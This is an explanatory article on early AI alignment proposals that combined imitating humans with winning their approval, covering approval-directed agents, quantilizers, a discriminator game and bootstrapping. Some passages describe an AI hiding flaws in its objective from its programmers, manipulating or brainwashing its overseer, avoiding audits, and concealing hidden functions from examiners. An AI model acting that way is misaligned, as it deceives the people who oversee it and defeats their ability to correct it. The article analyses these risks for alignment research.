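# Early AI alignment proposals that combined imitating humans with winning their approval

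## What problem were these proposals meant to solve?

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial intelligence systems that do what their operators intend. Between 2014 and 2017, a small group of researchers proposed systems that would choose actions by two tests, whether a human would plausibly take them and whether a human would rate them highly. The main authors were Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in the same city. Their schemes combined the tests in different ways. One used a second AI to distinguish the machine's work from a person's, while another chose at random from the better actions a person might take. All of them were alternatives to the standard picture of an intelligent agent as a machine that maximizes some number.

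### The trouble with maximizing

The *objective* is the number being maximized, such as points in a game or money in an account. A *policy* is the rule a system uses to pick its action in each situation. The rule can be random, with a probability for every action. *Maximization* is the search for the action or policy with the highest expected value of the objective. If the objective covers everything that matters, no other method can do better.

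The worry was that an AI system's objective might leave out something that matters. MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement of work by Taylor, gives the example of a system whose task is to win money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it can expect to earn $1 million by trading in the ordinary way, or $500 million by betting on a crash and then causing it. A system that maximizes profit would cause the crash without malfunctioning, because its objective doesn't count the harm to everyone else.

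*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, quotes a general form of this argument from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. When a system optimizes a function of *n* variables but the objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because any change to them that raises the score even slightly is worth making. If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result.

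Greater ability makes this problem worse. A program that learns a video game by maximizing points may find a glitch that yields enormous scores, and it will then exploit the glitch instead of playing the game. A weaker learner would not have found the glitch and would have played more or less as its programmers hoped. Taylor and colleagues also point out that a system has an incentive to hide a defect in its objective if it can predict that its programmers would repair it, because the repair would lower its score on the original objective.

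A modest goal doesn't help much either. A system instructed to make exactly 1,000 paperclips can still spend every resource it can reach on making sure that there are 1,000 and that its sensors have not miscounted. The designers want it to pursue its goal less intensely. Taylor and colleagues called this *mild optimization* and considered it an open problem, since many systems at the time were mild only because they lacked power.

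In 2016 these concerns rested mostly on arguments about future machines, with some evidence from game-playing systems that exploited glitches. The agenda still set a strict standard. It did not count a safety method as a solution if the method depended on the system failing to learn some discoverable fact or think of some strategy.

Researchers could respond by writing better objectives or by building systems that stay safe when the objective is somewhat wrong. Writing a complete objective by hand seemed hopeless to Taylor and colleagues, and they doubted that anyone could be confident a machine had learned the true one. So they considered giving the system the objective "do what a trusted human would have done", assuming the human had some time to think.

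### Imitation and approval

*Imitation*, or mimicry, means training a system to produce what a human would have produced in the same situation. In the stock-market example, suppose a reckless human trader trades normally 99% of the time and goes for the crash 1% of the time. A perfect imitator does both at the same rates. It seeks profit only to the extent that the trader did, and it will earn no more than the trader would have.

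In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano (2016) argued that imitation was already the dominant way to train machine learning systems, though few researchers described it that way. Object recognition systems copy the people who label pictures, and translation systems copy translators. The main exceptions were game playing and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Christiano expected that imitators might stop working as they grew, and that developers would then replace them or add something else, but he did not expect them to become dangerous.

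It is harder to say what an imitator will do when it cannot match the human, because its behaviour then depends on how it approximates the human's. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano wrote that the obvious fix is to go back to maximization. The system could infer what the person was trying to achieve and maximize that, or it could maximize a rater's score for how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. He called this a sensible response, and the only one that researchers really understood. But it also brings back some of the difficulties that made imitation attractive.

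*Approval* is the rating that an overseer gives to an action, where the overseer is the person, possibly with AI tools to help, whose judgement the system learns from. The overseer rates the action itself and does not wait for its later results. Christiano's *Abstract approval-direction* has the agent pick the action *a* with the highest value of *V(a)*, the extent to which the human operator would consider *a* a good action upon reflection. Set beside an ordinary goal-directed agent, whose utility function *U* scores outcomes, the two rules are

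$$a_{\text{approval}} = \arg\max_a V(a), \qquad a_{\text{goal}} = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(\text{outcome}) \mid a].$$

Both rules pick the action with the highest score, so an approval-directed agent will still choose the crash if the overseer would mistakenly rate it highly. The rules differ in what they score, with the left one relying on the overseer's foresight and the right one on the machine's. Approval-direction had a working precedent in TAMER, a framework that Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published in 2009, in which a learner pursues a human trainer's short-term approval.

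Christiano later called such designs *act-based* agents, a name he credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. These agents serve a user's short-term preferences about what to do next and have no long-term goal of their own.

A *base distribution* gives the probability of each action before anyone selects among them by score. It might be how likely a human is to take each action, which for the reckless trader means 99% and 1%. Taylor's *quantilizer* draws at random from the top-scoring fraction of such a distribution, which makes it a compromise between imitating a human and maximizing the score.

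### Measuring distance from human behaviour

To say how far a machine has moved from its human model, researchers commonly use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *KL divergence*. For two probability distributions *P* and *Q* over the same actions *x*,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

To compute the KL divergence of *P* from *Q*, we divide each action's probability under *P* by its probability under *Q*, take the logarithm, and average over actions drawn from *P*. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

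Let *H* be the reckless trader, with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, and let *A* be a machine that trades normally half the time and causes a crash the other half. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(A \,\|\, H) = 0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.01} \approx -0.34 + 1.96 \approx 1.61 \text{ nats}.$$

A machine that always causes a crash has a value of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. The measure grows only logarithmically, so even large changes in behaviour produce small numbers. Turning a one-in-a-million act into a certainty gives about 13.8 nats.

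The order of the two distributions also matters. Swapping them in the example lowers the result to about 0.64. The difference is starker for a machine that never causes a crash. Its divergence from machine to human is only 0.01 nats, because everything it does is something the trader usually does. The divergence from human to machine is infinite, because the trader sometimes causes a crash and the machine gives that no probability. The machine-to-human direction is usually the one to watch for safety, because it is sensitive to acts the human would hardly ever take. Making a faithful copy requires the human-to-machine direction, which is sensitive to human acts that the machine leaves out.

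### The adversarial idea

The formula needs the human's probabilities, and nobody can write those down for essays or engineering plans. All that anyone has is samples. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced a way to learn from samples alone in 2014, the *generative adversarial network*. It consists of two models. A generator *G* produces artificial examples. A *discriminator* *D* receives an example, real or artificial, and outputs the probability that it is real. Training pulls the two in opposite directions:

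$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{real}}[\ln D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim G}[\ln(1 - D(x))].$$

Training adjusts the discriminator to label examples correctly and the generator to make those labels wrong. If the real examples are human actions and both sources supply equally many, the best possible discriminator gives an action *x* the probability *H(x)* / (*H(x)* + *A(x)*) of being human. In the trading example, it would give a crash a 0.01/0.51, or about 2%, chance of being human, and an ordinary trade a 66% chance. The machine could then become harder to detect by causing fewer crashes. When it matches the trader exactly, the discriminator gives every action a 50% chance and there is nothing left to learn.

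So a good discriminator estimates from examples the same ratio that the KL formula uses. Taylor and colleagues proposed using this to train a system to answer questions as a particular person would, with the discriminator guessing whether the person or the machine wrote each answer. They also recognized that if the discriminator can judge grammar but not content, the answering system learns to write grammatical answers but isn't trained to make them correct.

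### When the ideas appeared

Christiano published most of his posts on a Medium blog about what he called AI control. Copies later went up on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles, so the dates on those copies can be later than the original dates. Taylor and colleagues' reference list gives the Medium dates of several posts, including *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, in which Christiano sought to combine imitation with approval. *How common is imitation?* was published by 4 February 2016, the date on its Arbital copy, but may be older. The original date of *Against mimicry* is uncertain.

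| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Goodfellow and colleagues introduce generative adversarial networks |
| 1 December 2014 | Christiano describes approval-directed agents |
| 21 December 2014 | Christiano suggests that a weak overseer could become a stronger one with the help of the agents it trains |
| 19 September 2015 | Christiano publishes *Mimicry and meeting halfway* |
| 28 November 2015 | Christiano restates the approval idea in *Abstract approval-direction* |
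| 29 November 2015 | MIRI announces Taylor's quantilizer paper, for a workshop at the AAAI-16 conference |
| 1 April 2016 | Christiano sets out the "informed oversight" problem: how an overseer can know enough to judge an agent's work |
| 2016 | Taylor and colleagues list human imitation, informed oversight and mild optimization among eight research problems |
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues train reinforcement learners on human preferences between short clips of behaviour |

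The 2017 work led towards reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which later became a standard part of language-model training.

### Six hopes

Together, the proposals rested on the six hopes below, though their authors did not all expect the same things and no single proposal covered all six.

1. **The AI does nothing its human would not do.** Taylor and colleagues put this in a looser form: if the system optimizes the imitation target correctly, the outcome is no worse than if the trusted human had had the AI's capabilities. That leaves room for acts the human has never been able to take.

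2. **The AI does not optimize for outcomes in the world.** Its score belongs to the act, so it should have no reason of its own to gather resources, prevent its own shutdown or steer events towards some later state.

3. **Moderate errors about human wishes are survivable.** A system with a rough and partly wrong picture of its user should still behave well enough for the user to notice the error and correct it.

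4. **A flawed score does limited harm.** Taylor gave this one a number. The expected cost of a quantilizer that draws from the top 10% of a base distribution is at most ten times the expected cost of drawing from the whole distribution.

5. **The method works although human and machine have different abilities.** Christiano expected practical systems to be very powerful in some respects and below human level in others. Taylor and colleagues mention a machine that copies screwdrivers without having the exact shades of paint: it may easily see that its copies are wrong and be unable to make better ones.

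6. **People can understand and judge each act.** An overseer cleverer than the machine may not be enough for this. As Taylor and colleagues observe, a program could plagiarize a novel far more easily than a reader could discover the theft.

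## Why was neither approval nor imitation thought to be enough alone?

Imitating humans and winning their approval are both smaller tasks for an AI system than bringing about a good future. In *Act based agents*, Christiano argued that this shared feature deserved more attention. He also counted a third kind of system as act-based, the *narrow value learner*, which works out what the user is trying to get done and takes the action the user would prefer.

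Suppose a landlord emails a tenant to propose a higher rent, and the tenant's AI system must reply. An approval-directed agent would consider many drafts, predict how the tenant would rate each one, and send the one with the highest predicted rating. An imitation learner would send what the tenant would have written, including any clumsy phrasing. A narrow value learner would infer that the tenant wants to keep the flat, pay less and stay on good terms, and would write a reply that serves those wishes. None of the three needs a theory of what would make the tenant's life go well.

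Christiano admitted that he couldn't say exactly what makes a preference narrow. A chess player may want to castle, to keep a bishop, to win the game, to earn respect for winning, and to live a fulfilling life. Each wish is broader than the one before, and there is no obvious point at which they stop being narrow. Preferences can also be narrower than wanting to castle, such as preferences about the steps of thinking that produce the move.

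### The crater

The safety argument was that an act-based agent could be quite wrong about its user and still behave acceptably. Even a vague understanding of people is enough to predict that users would not approve of an action that kills them, take it themselves, or want it as a means to anything else. An agent guided by any one of these predictions should therefore avoid it.

Christiano pictured the possible interpretations of human preferences as a landscape with one right answer, surrounded by a "massive crater" of good-enough ones. Developers only have to land somewhere in the crater, because an agent there will ask the user what to do and won't manipulate them, which over time brings it to the right answer.

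*Abstract approval-direction* applies the same reasoning to an AI system that is considering whether to take its user's brain apart to learn everything it can about the user's wishes. A system that wants to satisfy those wishes as well as possible might decide that the information justifies the harm. An approval-directed agent can reject the plan without settling any philosophical question, because it can easily predict that the user would say no. Similarly, it switches off if the user rates that more highly than staying on, even if it calculates that it could serve the user better by staying on.

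Mistakes by the overseer should also do less damage than a badly written goal. In his 2014 post *Approval directed agents*, Christiano imagined an apathetic overseer who evaluates actions only superficially. He expected this to produce a lackadaisical agent rather than a hostile one. Someone would soon notice the mistake, unless the overseer had deliberately approved of actions that concealed it.

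Some rating mistakes have worse consequences. In Christiano's example, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes the overseer knows whether it will. Suppose the overseer always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other. Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent drives across. The overseer can prevent this by making the penalty for needless caution small. If a safe crossing gets 1, a needless detour 0.999 and a collapse 0 (the numbers are invented), the detour has the higher expected rating, about 0.999 compared with 0.99.

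Yudkowsky objected to the crater argument. A system that learns to predict people might generalize that they take, and approve of, whatever actions maximize expected utility. If its idea of "utility" differed a little from theirs, it could predict that the user would endorse something fatal. Christiano replied that a person would find this prediction comically bad, so the only question was how hard it would be for a machine to recognize that too.

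This is a good reply for an agent that chooses among ordinary actions, but a weaker one for an agent that searches a huge range of actions for the highest predicted rating. A predictor can be right about almost every action and badly wrong about a few strange ones, and a wide search tends to find those.

### Only as much foresight as the user

Act-based agents gain robustness by giving up any foresight beyond that of their users. An approval-directed chess program plays the moves it expects its overseer to rate highly. If the overseer is an average club player, the program may find a winning sacrifice and still not play it, because it predicts a low rating. Christiano put the limit at the lesser of the agent's and the overseer's abilities, since the agent takes an action only when it looks good to both.

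The overseer has to know everything the AI knows, but doesn't have to know more than that. Christiano imagined an AI system choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer only has to judge which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given the evidence and thinking time that the AI has.

Christiano said that users would need to be roughly the intellectual peers of their machines. This is a demanding requirement, but he thought it was realistic if users only had to be "within striking distance". A person might take a few days to evaluate a decision that the AI made in seconds. Users could also delegate the evaluation to people they trust.

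The agent predicts the ratings, so the overseer doesn't have to rate every action. One person can oversee many agents, and the agents can predict what that person would say after hours of thought. The ratings can also cover steps in an agent's reasoning, such as which lines a chess program should explore. Many small steps that each seem sensible to the overseer might then add up to better chess than the overseer could play.

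Christiano's main answer was *bootstrapping*, in which AI systems help people oversee stronger AI systems. An unaided person first oversees a weak agent. Once that agent works, it becomes the person's assistant, and together they can judge actions the person could not judge alone. They then oversee a stronger agent, which becomes the next assistant, and so on. The process depends on each overseer recognizing a better overseer and approving of the change.

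Christiano developed this into a scheme called ALBA, and later into iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). Amplification combines several copies of an agent into a group that is more capable than any one copy, but is slow and takes a lot of computing power to run. Distillation trains a single faster model to do what the group does. The developers then amplify the new model and repeat the process. Christiano did not intend human overseers to be part of the process forever. He wanted a method that would last until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable, and he saw little reason to plan beyond that.

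### When the rater can be fooled

A machine trained to win approval can also raise its score by changing the judge's mind. *Abstract approval-direction* describes how this could happen once human ratings serve as training data. The actions that score best may be ones that distort a person's judgement merely by being seen. For example, a proposal could be so persuasive that its reader stops checking it. Christiano noted that some safety researchers considered this problem a deal-breaker.

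Paul Christiano didn't expect manipulation to be a serious problem in practice, but he saw that imitation carried less risk of it. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he suggested that approval suits weak reasoners, which are unlikely to fool the user, and that imitation suits very powerful ones, which can copy human behaviour. But a machine's abilities don't all improve together, so a system may learn to manipulate its user before it can imitate them.

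A system might write extremely persuasive engineering reports without being able to do sound engineering. It would be too persuasive for anyone to rely on approval, and it could not imitate a competent engineer, so neither method would be both safe and useful for this system.

### Is an approval-directed agent still a maximizer?

An agent that picks the highest-rated action is still maximizing a number, which the proposals were meant to avoid. *Possibility of act-based agents*, IssaRice's notes on the debate, distinguishes two worries. The agent might trick its overseer into giving high ratings, as any maximizer would. Or the best way to predict the overseer might involve creating something goal-directed inside the agent, which could eventually overpower the approval-seeking layer around it.

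One reply to the worry about tricks is that the agent chooses individual actions, not long sequences. Suppose brainwashing the overseer takes ten steps. An ordinary reward maximizer may take the first step because of what it gains after the tenth. An approval-directed agent takes the first step only if the overseer would rate that step highly, so the plot fails if any step looks bad. But IssaRice pointed out that this depends on what counts as one action. Christiano sometimes wrote as if "help me stay in control" were a single action, and an action that large could include all ten steps.

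Christiano also proposed making the agent's internal decisions approval-directed. It would run a calculation because the overseer would approve of running it, not because the calculation helps to raise the final rating. An agent built this way wouldn't search for errors in the overseer's ratings, since the overseer wouldn't approve of the search. The agent can't choose every calculation this way, because checking for approval is itself a calculation. Christiano answered that the lowest-level steps simply follow the program, as they do in a goal-directed machine.

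It is hard to see how developers would get this internal structure from training. Christiano warned in 2014 that if they searched for intelligent agents by testing their behaviour, they would have little control over how those agents worked inside. An agent that maximized approval in the tests might not do so elsewhere. He thought people were unlikely to build AI this way, but training a neural network is much closer to that search than to writing an approval-directed program by hand, so the warning mattered more than he had expected. However, he later came to believe that such a search could probably produce approval-directed agents.

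A 2026 post, *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, defends the approval idea on other grounds, building on a comparison Abram Demski made in 2018. A machine that tries to maximize the output of a utility function has a reason to edit the function so that the output goes up. It loses that reason if it evaluates every plan with its current function, because that function gives a low score to the plan to edit it. Demski suggested treating the overseer the same way. A plan to brainwash the overseer might earn high ratings afterwards, but the overseer as they are today would reject it.

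In the post's human example, someone who admires an honest person may want that person's approval but refuse to get it by deception, because they can imagine what the person would think of the plan.

Two problems remain, and the post does not claim to solve them. No human can inspect the billions or trillions of plans that an AI might consider, so the AI needs a learned substitute for the overseer, and the substitute may be wrong. The substitute also knows only what the overseer knows, so it can't judge a plan in an area of physics the overseer has never heard of. Christiano proposed bootstrapping to solve both problems, but the post expresses doubt that it would work.

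The agent is still a maximizer, and the replies only change what it maximizes. That helps with plans that would look bad to the overseer in advance, but not with actions that look good and aren't.

### The copycat

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano considered the simplest imitator, a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. A copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it won't hatch an elaborate scheme to take over the world unless the user would. He called this protection exceptionally simple and robust.

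He didn't think the obvious objections to imitation were serious. A person is never in a robot's position, but they can operate the robot by remote control, which puts their actions in the same format as the robot's. If the person operates it badly, the robot can imitate a person who has AI help. Predicting a person seems a roundabout way to solve a problem, but the predictor can use ordinary problem-solving tools. For instance, a planning algorithm might help predict which plan the person will choose.

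The serious objection to imitation is that the machine may be unable to do what the human does, because copying how a person solves a problem can be harder than solving it. Christiano called this inability the key challenge for imitation in *imitation and justification*, which discusses an AI system that learns Go by copying human moves.

*Against mimicry* illustrates this with a robot that learns to stack blocks from a human demonstrator. The human succeeds in 95% of attempts, taking about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks successfully, but its failures look almost exactly like the human's.

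Anyone who wanted a stack of blocks would choose the slow robot. To see what an imitation score would choose, treat a quick success, a slow success and a collapse as three different actions. The human's probabilities for them are 0.95, 0 and 0.05. If the robot always fails, its KL divergence from the human is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{robot} \,\|\, \text{human}) = 1 \cdot \ln\frac{1}{0.05} \approx 3.0 \text{ nats}.$$

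The human never stacks slowly, so if the robot does so with any probability *s* above zero, the sum includes the term *s* ln(*s*/0), which is infinite. A robot that succeeds slowly once in a thousand attempts is therefore rated infinitely worse than one that fails every time.

A discriminator gives a similar result. Suppose it classifies a single attempt, equally likely to come from the human or the robot, using the frequency of each outcome for both. With the robot that always fails, it labels every quick success human and every collapse robotic. This is correct for all of the robot's attempts and 95% of the human's, so its overall accuracy is 97.5%, compared with 100% for the slow robot.

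| What the robot does | Successful stacks | Chance of matching a random human attempt | KL divergence, robot from human | Ideal discriminator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 0% | 5% | 3.0 nats | 97.5% |
| Stacks slowly 95% of the time, fails 5% | 95% | 0.25% | Infinite | 97.5% |
| Always stacks slowly | 100% | 0% | Infinite | 100% |

The most useful robot is the worst imitator on every measure. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the robot that always fails from the one that fails 5% of the time, but the adversarial training objective does. With an ideal discriminator, training minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect copy and about 0.69 nats for behaviour that never overlaps with the original. The robot that always fails scores 0.59, the one that fails 5% of the time scores 0.66, and the slow one scores 0.69. Training would therefore push the robot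 towards failing every time.

Reversing the KL divergence doesn't help. The divergence from human to robot is infinite for all three, because none of them ever stacks quickly. Even if the robot could stack quickly once in a million attempts, failing the rest of the time would still score slightly better than usually stacking slowly. The divergence would be about 12.9 nats if it failed on all other attempts, and about 13.1 nats if it stacked slowly on 95% of attempts and failed on nearly all the others.

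Christiano concluded that a real imitator lacks the copycat's guarantee. He added that people shouldn't even want it, because the right behaviour in this case is something the human never does.

The divergence would also be infinite for a robot that threw the blocks at the demonstrator. The human never does this or stacks slowly, so the formula doesn't distinguish harmless departures from dangerous ones. Someone has to judge that stacking slowly is acceptable and throwing is not. Imitation therefore needs some form of approval, just as approval needs something to stop the machine from manipulating its judge. Christiano tried to remedy this with a game in which the human demonstrates the task in a way the machine can copy, while a discriminator tries to tell the human and the machine apart.

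### Do small defects compound?

In 2018, Yudkowsky raised a different problem with Christiano's plan to build capable systems out of many imitations of people. He accepted that an exact imitation of a decent person would be as trustworthy as that person, and he considered this a real advance over training a machine to maximize approval. But he worried about what would happen if the imitation were slightly wrong.

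He gave the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to test whether the program works, but much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to transmit phone signals. An exact copy of an honest programmer wouldn't add a hidden transmitter, and presumably neither would a copy that was slightly less intelligent but otherwise identical. But if all we know is that a human examiner can't tell the copy from the original, the copy could have any flaw that the examiner can't detect.

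Bootstrapping might make this worse. Each new model learns from a group made of earlier models, so it can copy their flaws. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each round of training corrupts 1% of the decisions that were still sound. Without repairs, about 39% are corrupt after 50 rounds. If the overseers find and repair half of all corrupt decisions in every round, the share stays at about 1%. The result therefore depends on whether the overseers can recognize the flaws, and Yudkowsky worried that they would miss some.

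He also doubted that a system made of good parts would itself be good. Honest people could each carry out one small step of a computer program without knowing what the program was for, and their honesty would have no effect on what it did. He also thought that accurate imitation might require a dangerously capable machine. For example, playing Go so much like the nineteenth-century master Shusaku that a scholar can't tell the difference is harder than beating him.

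Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible but said that his plan didn't rely on it. He wanted errors to make the system less competent without making it dangerous. The developers would start with weak agents that had no harmful aims and combine them without introducing any. At each stage, a smarter overseer would examine the weaker agent's reasoning for signs of trouble, and other methods would search for situations where the agent might behave especially badly. He regarded both as hard unsolved problems, and wrote that he would largely accept that his approach was doomed if someone convinced him that either was impossible.

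Christiano also rejected the idea that the scheme had to work on the first try, since researchers could test many smaller versions whose failures would not be catastrophic. He thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that solutions to alignment would keep working as AI systems grew, and he estimated that Yudkowsky was more than 90% sure they wouldn't. He traced much of the dispute to whether difficult thinking can be split into pieces that limited agents understand, and he hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

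## How was a discriminator meant to train human-like success?

Christiano's remedy for the block-stacking robot was to have the human adapt to what the machine can copy. *Mimicry and meeting halfway* turns this into a game with three players. Hugh is the human overseer, Arthur is the AI system that has to learn the task, and Eva is a second AI system that serves as the discriminator.

### The rules of the game

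The game starts with a task, such as writing an explanatory document of a certain quality. Nobody has to define the quality formally. In each round Hugh and Arthur both attempt the task, and Eva looks at their work and guesses who produced what.

- **Hugh** must always complete the task. Within that limit, he tries to make Eva mistake his work for Arthur's.
- **Arthur** tries to make Eva mistake its work for Hugh's. It has no other information about what the task is.
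- **Eva** tries to guess correctly.

Eva receives +1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one, and Arthur receives the opposite. If Eva is right with probability *p*, the expected payoffs are

$$\text{Eva: } p - (1-p) = 2p - 1, \qquad \text{Arthur: } 1 - 2p.$$

Eva can always average 0 by tossing a coin. So the best average Arthur can achieve against a competent Eva is also 0, which it reaches when its work looks just like Hugh's.

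Arthur learns to complete the task because Hugh never fails at it, even though no payoff depends directly on whether Arthur succeeds. Suppose the document has to explain how a vaccine works, and Hugh's explanations are always right. Any wrong explanation must then be Arthur's, and once Eva has learned to recognize the errors, it will label the explanation as Arthur's. Arthur can stop losing only by getting the explanation right. This requires Eva to tell success from failure, which Christiano assumed it could learn to do.

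Hugh's part is to remove the differences between his writing and Arthur's that don't matter. Suppose he likes to open with a story from his childhood, and Arthur's attempts at such stories are incoherent. Eva will learn to look for a good story, and Arthur will work on its stories instead of its account of vaccines. Hugh can notice this and drop the stories. Eva then has to find another difference, and Arthur's mistakes about vaccines are an obvious one if it is still making them.

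The rule that Hugh always succeeds is strict because a perfect imitator would also copy his failures, and Eva would have no grounds for giving them a lower score.

Christiano assumed the game would settle at a point where one of the players is stuck. Either Eva can't tell Hugh from Arthur, or Hugh can't complete the task while looking like Arthur, or Arthur can't look like Hugh. The training has worked only in the first case. The game may also never settle. Christiano noted that experiments with generative adversarial networks had shown that the two models must be kept at roughly equal strength. If Eva catches every attempt with certainty, Arthur gets −1 whatever it does and can't tell which attempts came closer to fooling her.

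### What the machine can learn

At best, this game can teach what Christiano called the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur, which is whatever both can do in the same way. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, their intersection can't move at all. The intersection may therefore be much weaker than either of them.

The exact definition also involves Eva. Take all the ways of completing a task *X* and divide them into two sets, *H* and *A*. The intersection can complete *X* if Eva is unable to learn any division for which both of these statements are true:

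- Hugh can't learn to complete *X* in a way that belongs to *A*.
- Arthur can't learn to complete *X* in a way that belongs to *H*.

In the movement example, Eva can put walking in *H* and crawling in *A*, and both statements hold. If Arthur learns to walk, no division will work, because Arthur can reach Hugh's set if walking is in *H*, and Hugh can reach Arthur's set if walking is in *A*.

Christiano used this definition to work out what it means if the training fails. Suppose the game has settled and Arthur still can't complete *X*. Hugh always completes it, and Eva can distinguish success from failure, so Eva can tell them apart. Eva's rule also sorts the successful ways of doing *X* into those it would label as Hugh's and those it would label as Arthur's. If Arthur could learn any method labeled as Hugh's, it would use that method to fool Eva, and Hugh would likewise use any method he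 could learn that was labeled as Arthur's. Neither has done so, which means that Arthur can't learn the methods labeled as Hugh's and Hugh can't learn those labeled as Arthur's. By the definition, the intersection can't complete *X*.

Arthur therefore fails only when it has no human-like way to succeed, and Christiano thought that no scheme of this kind could offer more. But the intersection depends on what the players can learn, so it is smaller if Arthur is a poor learner or Hugh runs out of ideas. We then can't tell from Arthur's failure whether better players would have succeeded. A less perceptive Eva makes the intersection larger, because Eva can't distinguish methods that differ only in details it misses. Some of those details, such as the spacing between words, will be harmless, but others may not be.

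Christiano again relied on bootstrapping to get beyond a weak intersection, though he was less sure it would work here than for approval-directed agents.

### Auditing a few decisions

Hugh can't play a round for every decision that Arthur makes, so Christiano described a version for everyday use. Arthur receives information about its situation, including what its users want, and chooses an action *x*. Most of the time the system simply carries out *x*. Occasionally, either at random or because another AI system suspects an error, it pauses before acting and calls Hugh. An audit has four steps:

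1. Hugh and Eva study the situation, but neither of them sees *x*.
2. Hugh questions Eva to find out how it will judge, with help from AI assistants if he needs it.
3. Hugh produces his own action, *x′*. It has to do what he wants done and be likely to pass as Arthur's.
4. Eva sees both actions and guesses which is which, and the payoffs follow.

Hugh can't see *x*, so he can't copy it, and a persuasive action can't sway him while he decides what should happen. Such persuasion was the main danger in training a machine on approval.

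Arthur chooses *x* to maximize its expected payoff assuming that the audit takes place. This assumption makes no difference if all audits are random, but when suspicion triggers them, it removes an incentive to avoid audits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Eva would catch a careless action 90% of the time and a careful one 60% of the time, so Arthur's expected payoffs in an audit are −0.8 and −0.2. Suppose also that the careless action looks innocent and leads to an audit only 1% of the time, compared with 10% for the careful one. If Arthur counted every unaudited decision as zero, it would expect to lose 0.008 by being careless and 0.02 by being careful, and would learn to avoid audits instead of imitating Hugh.

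### The star in the video game

The game closely resembles an older method called *apprenticeship learning*, and Christiano set out the resemblance in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted machines to learn tasks like highway driving, which people can demonstrate but can't easily describe as a reward. They assumed that the expert is pursuing some unknown reward, and that this reward is a weighted sum of known *features*, such as the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car. A policy π then has the average feature totals

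$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right],$$

where *φ(s_t)* lists the features at time *t*, and *γ* is a number below 1 that gives later moments less weight. If *w* is the list of weights, the policy's expected reward is *w · μ(π)*.

The algorithm starts with a random policy and repeats two steps. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every machine policy so far by the widest margin, then uses reinforcement learning to find the policy with the highest reward under those weights. It stops when the margin is at most a small number *ε*.

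Finding the weights is Eva's job, because weights that favour the expert over every machine policy amount to a test for being the expert. Finding a policy that passes the test is Arthur's. The algorithm doesn't have to discover what the expert really wanted. If the machine's feature totals are within *ε* of the expert's totals, *μ_E*, then for any weights of length at most 1,

$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \le \varepsilon.$$

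The machine therefore does almost exactly as well as the expert on every reward of this kind, including the unknown one.

This guarantee assumes that the machine can optimize any such reward as well as the human can. Christiano considered what happens when it can't. In his example, a human player of a video game sometimes collects a star, which the machine can't do. Eva may learn that anyone who collects a star is human. Arthur then tries to get stars and scores very few points, although it could have scored as well as the human.

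Some invented numbers show how this happens. Stars and points are each measured from 0 to 1, and the human averages 0.5 for stars and 0.9 for points. Arthur can also reach 0.9 for points but always gets 0 for stars. Once Arthur matches the human's points, only the stars differ, so putting all the weight on stars gives the widest margin. Arthur then earns zero reward whether it gets 0.9 or 0.1 for points, so training no longer gives it any reason to score them. The margin stays at 0.5 however long training continues.

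In Christiano's version, the human sees that Eva's rule depends on stars and stops collecting them. He plays for the highest score he can get while looking like a machine. If he still reaches 0.9, Arthur already has a policy that matches him. If the stars were worth points, he gives up some of his score to provide a demonstration that Arthur can follow.

Christiano expected most cases to be harder than this one. The human and the machine might take different kinds of path through the game, and a person may find it difficult to move like a machine. He suggested that the human could direct an AI-controlled character with commands such as "move to point X", so that the paths would not look distinctively human. Another option was to start with the human's path and have an algorithm adjust it until it fooled Eva.

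In both methods, Eva has to train against Arthur's earlier strategies as well as the latest one. Otherwise the two could cycle, with Arthur returning to old tricks that Eva no longer checked for. Abbeel and Ng avoid this by comparing the expert with every earlier policy. Christiano also pointed out that in a game between two opposing sides, here Hugh and Arthur against Eva, it essentially doesn't matter who moves first. Eva can therefore fix its rule before Hugh acts, so Hugh has to understand only that rule, not everything Eva might have learned.

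The two accounts differ on whether the machine can outperform the expert it learns from. Abbeel and Ng promise performance "comparable to or better than" the expert's, while Christiano wrote that their framework will never do better. The difference comes from the last step, when the designers decide how to use the series of policies the algorithm has produced. If they blend the policies to match the expert's feature totals, the result performs within *ε* of the expert, which is roughly what Christiano described. They can also inspect the policies and choose one by hand. The theorem guarantees that at least one of them is no more than *ε* worse than the expert, and it sets no limit on how much better that policy can be.

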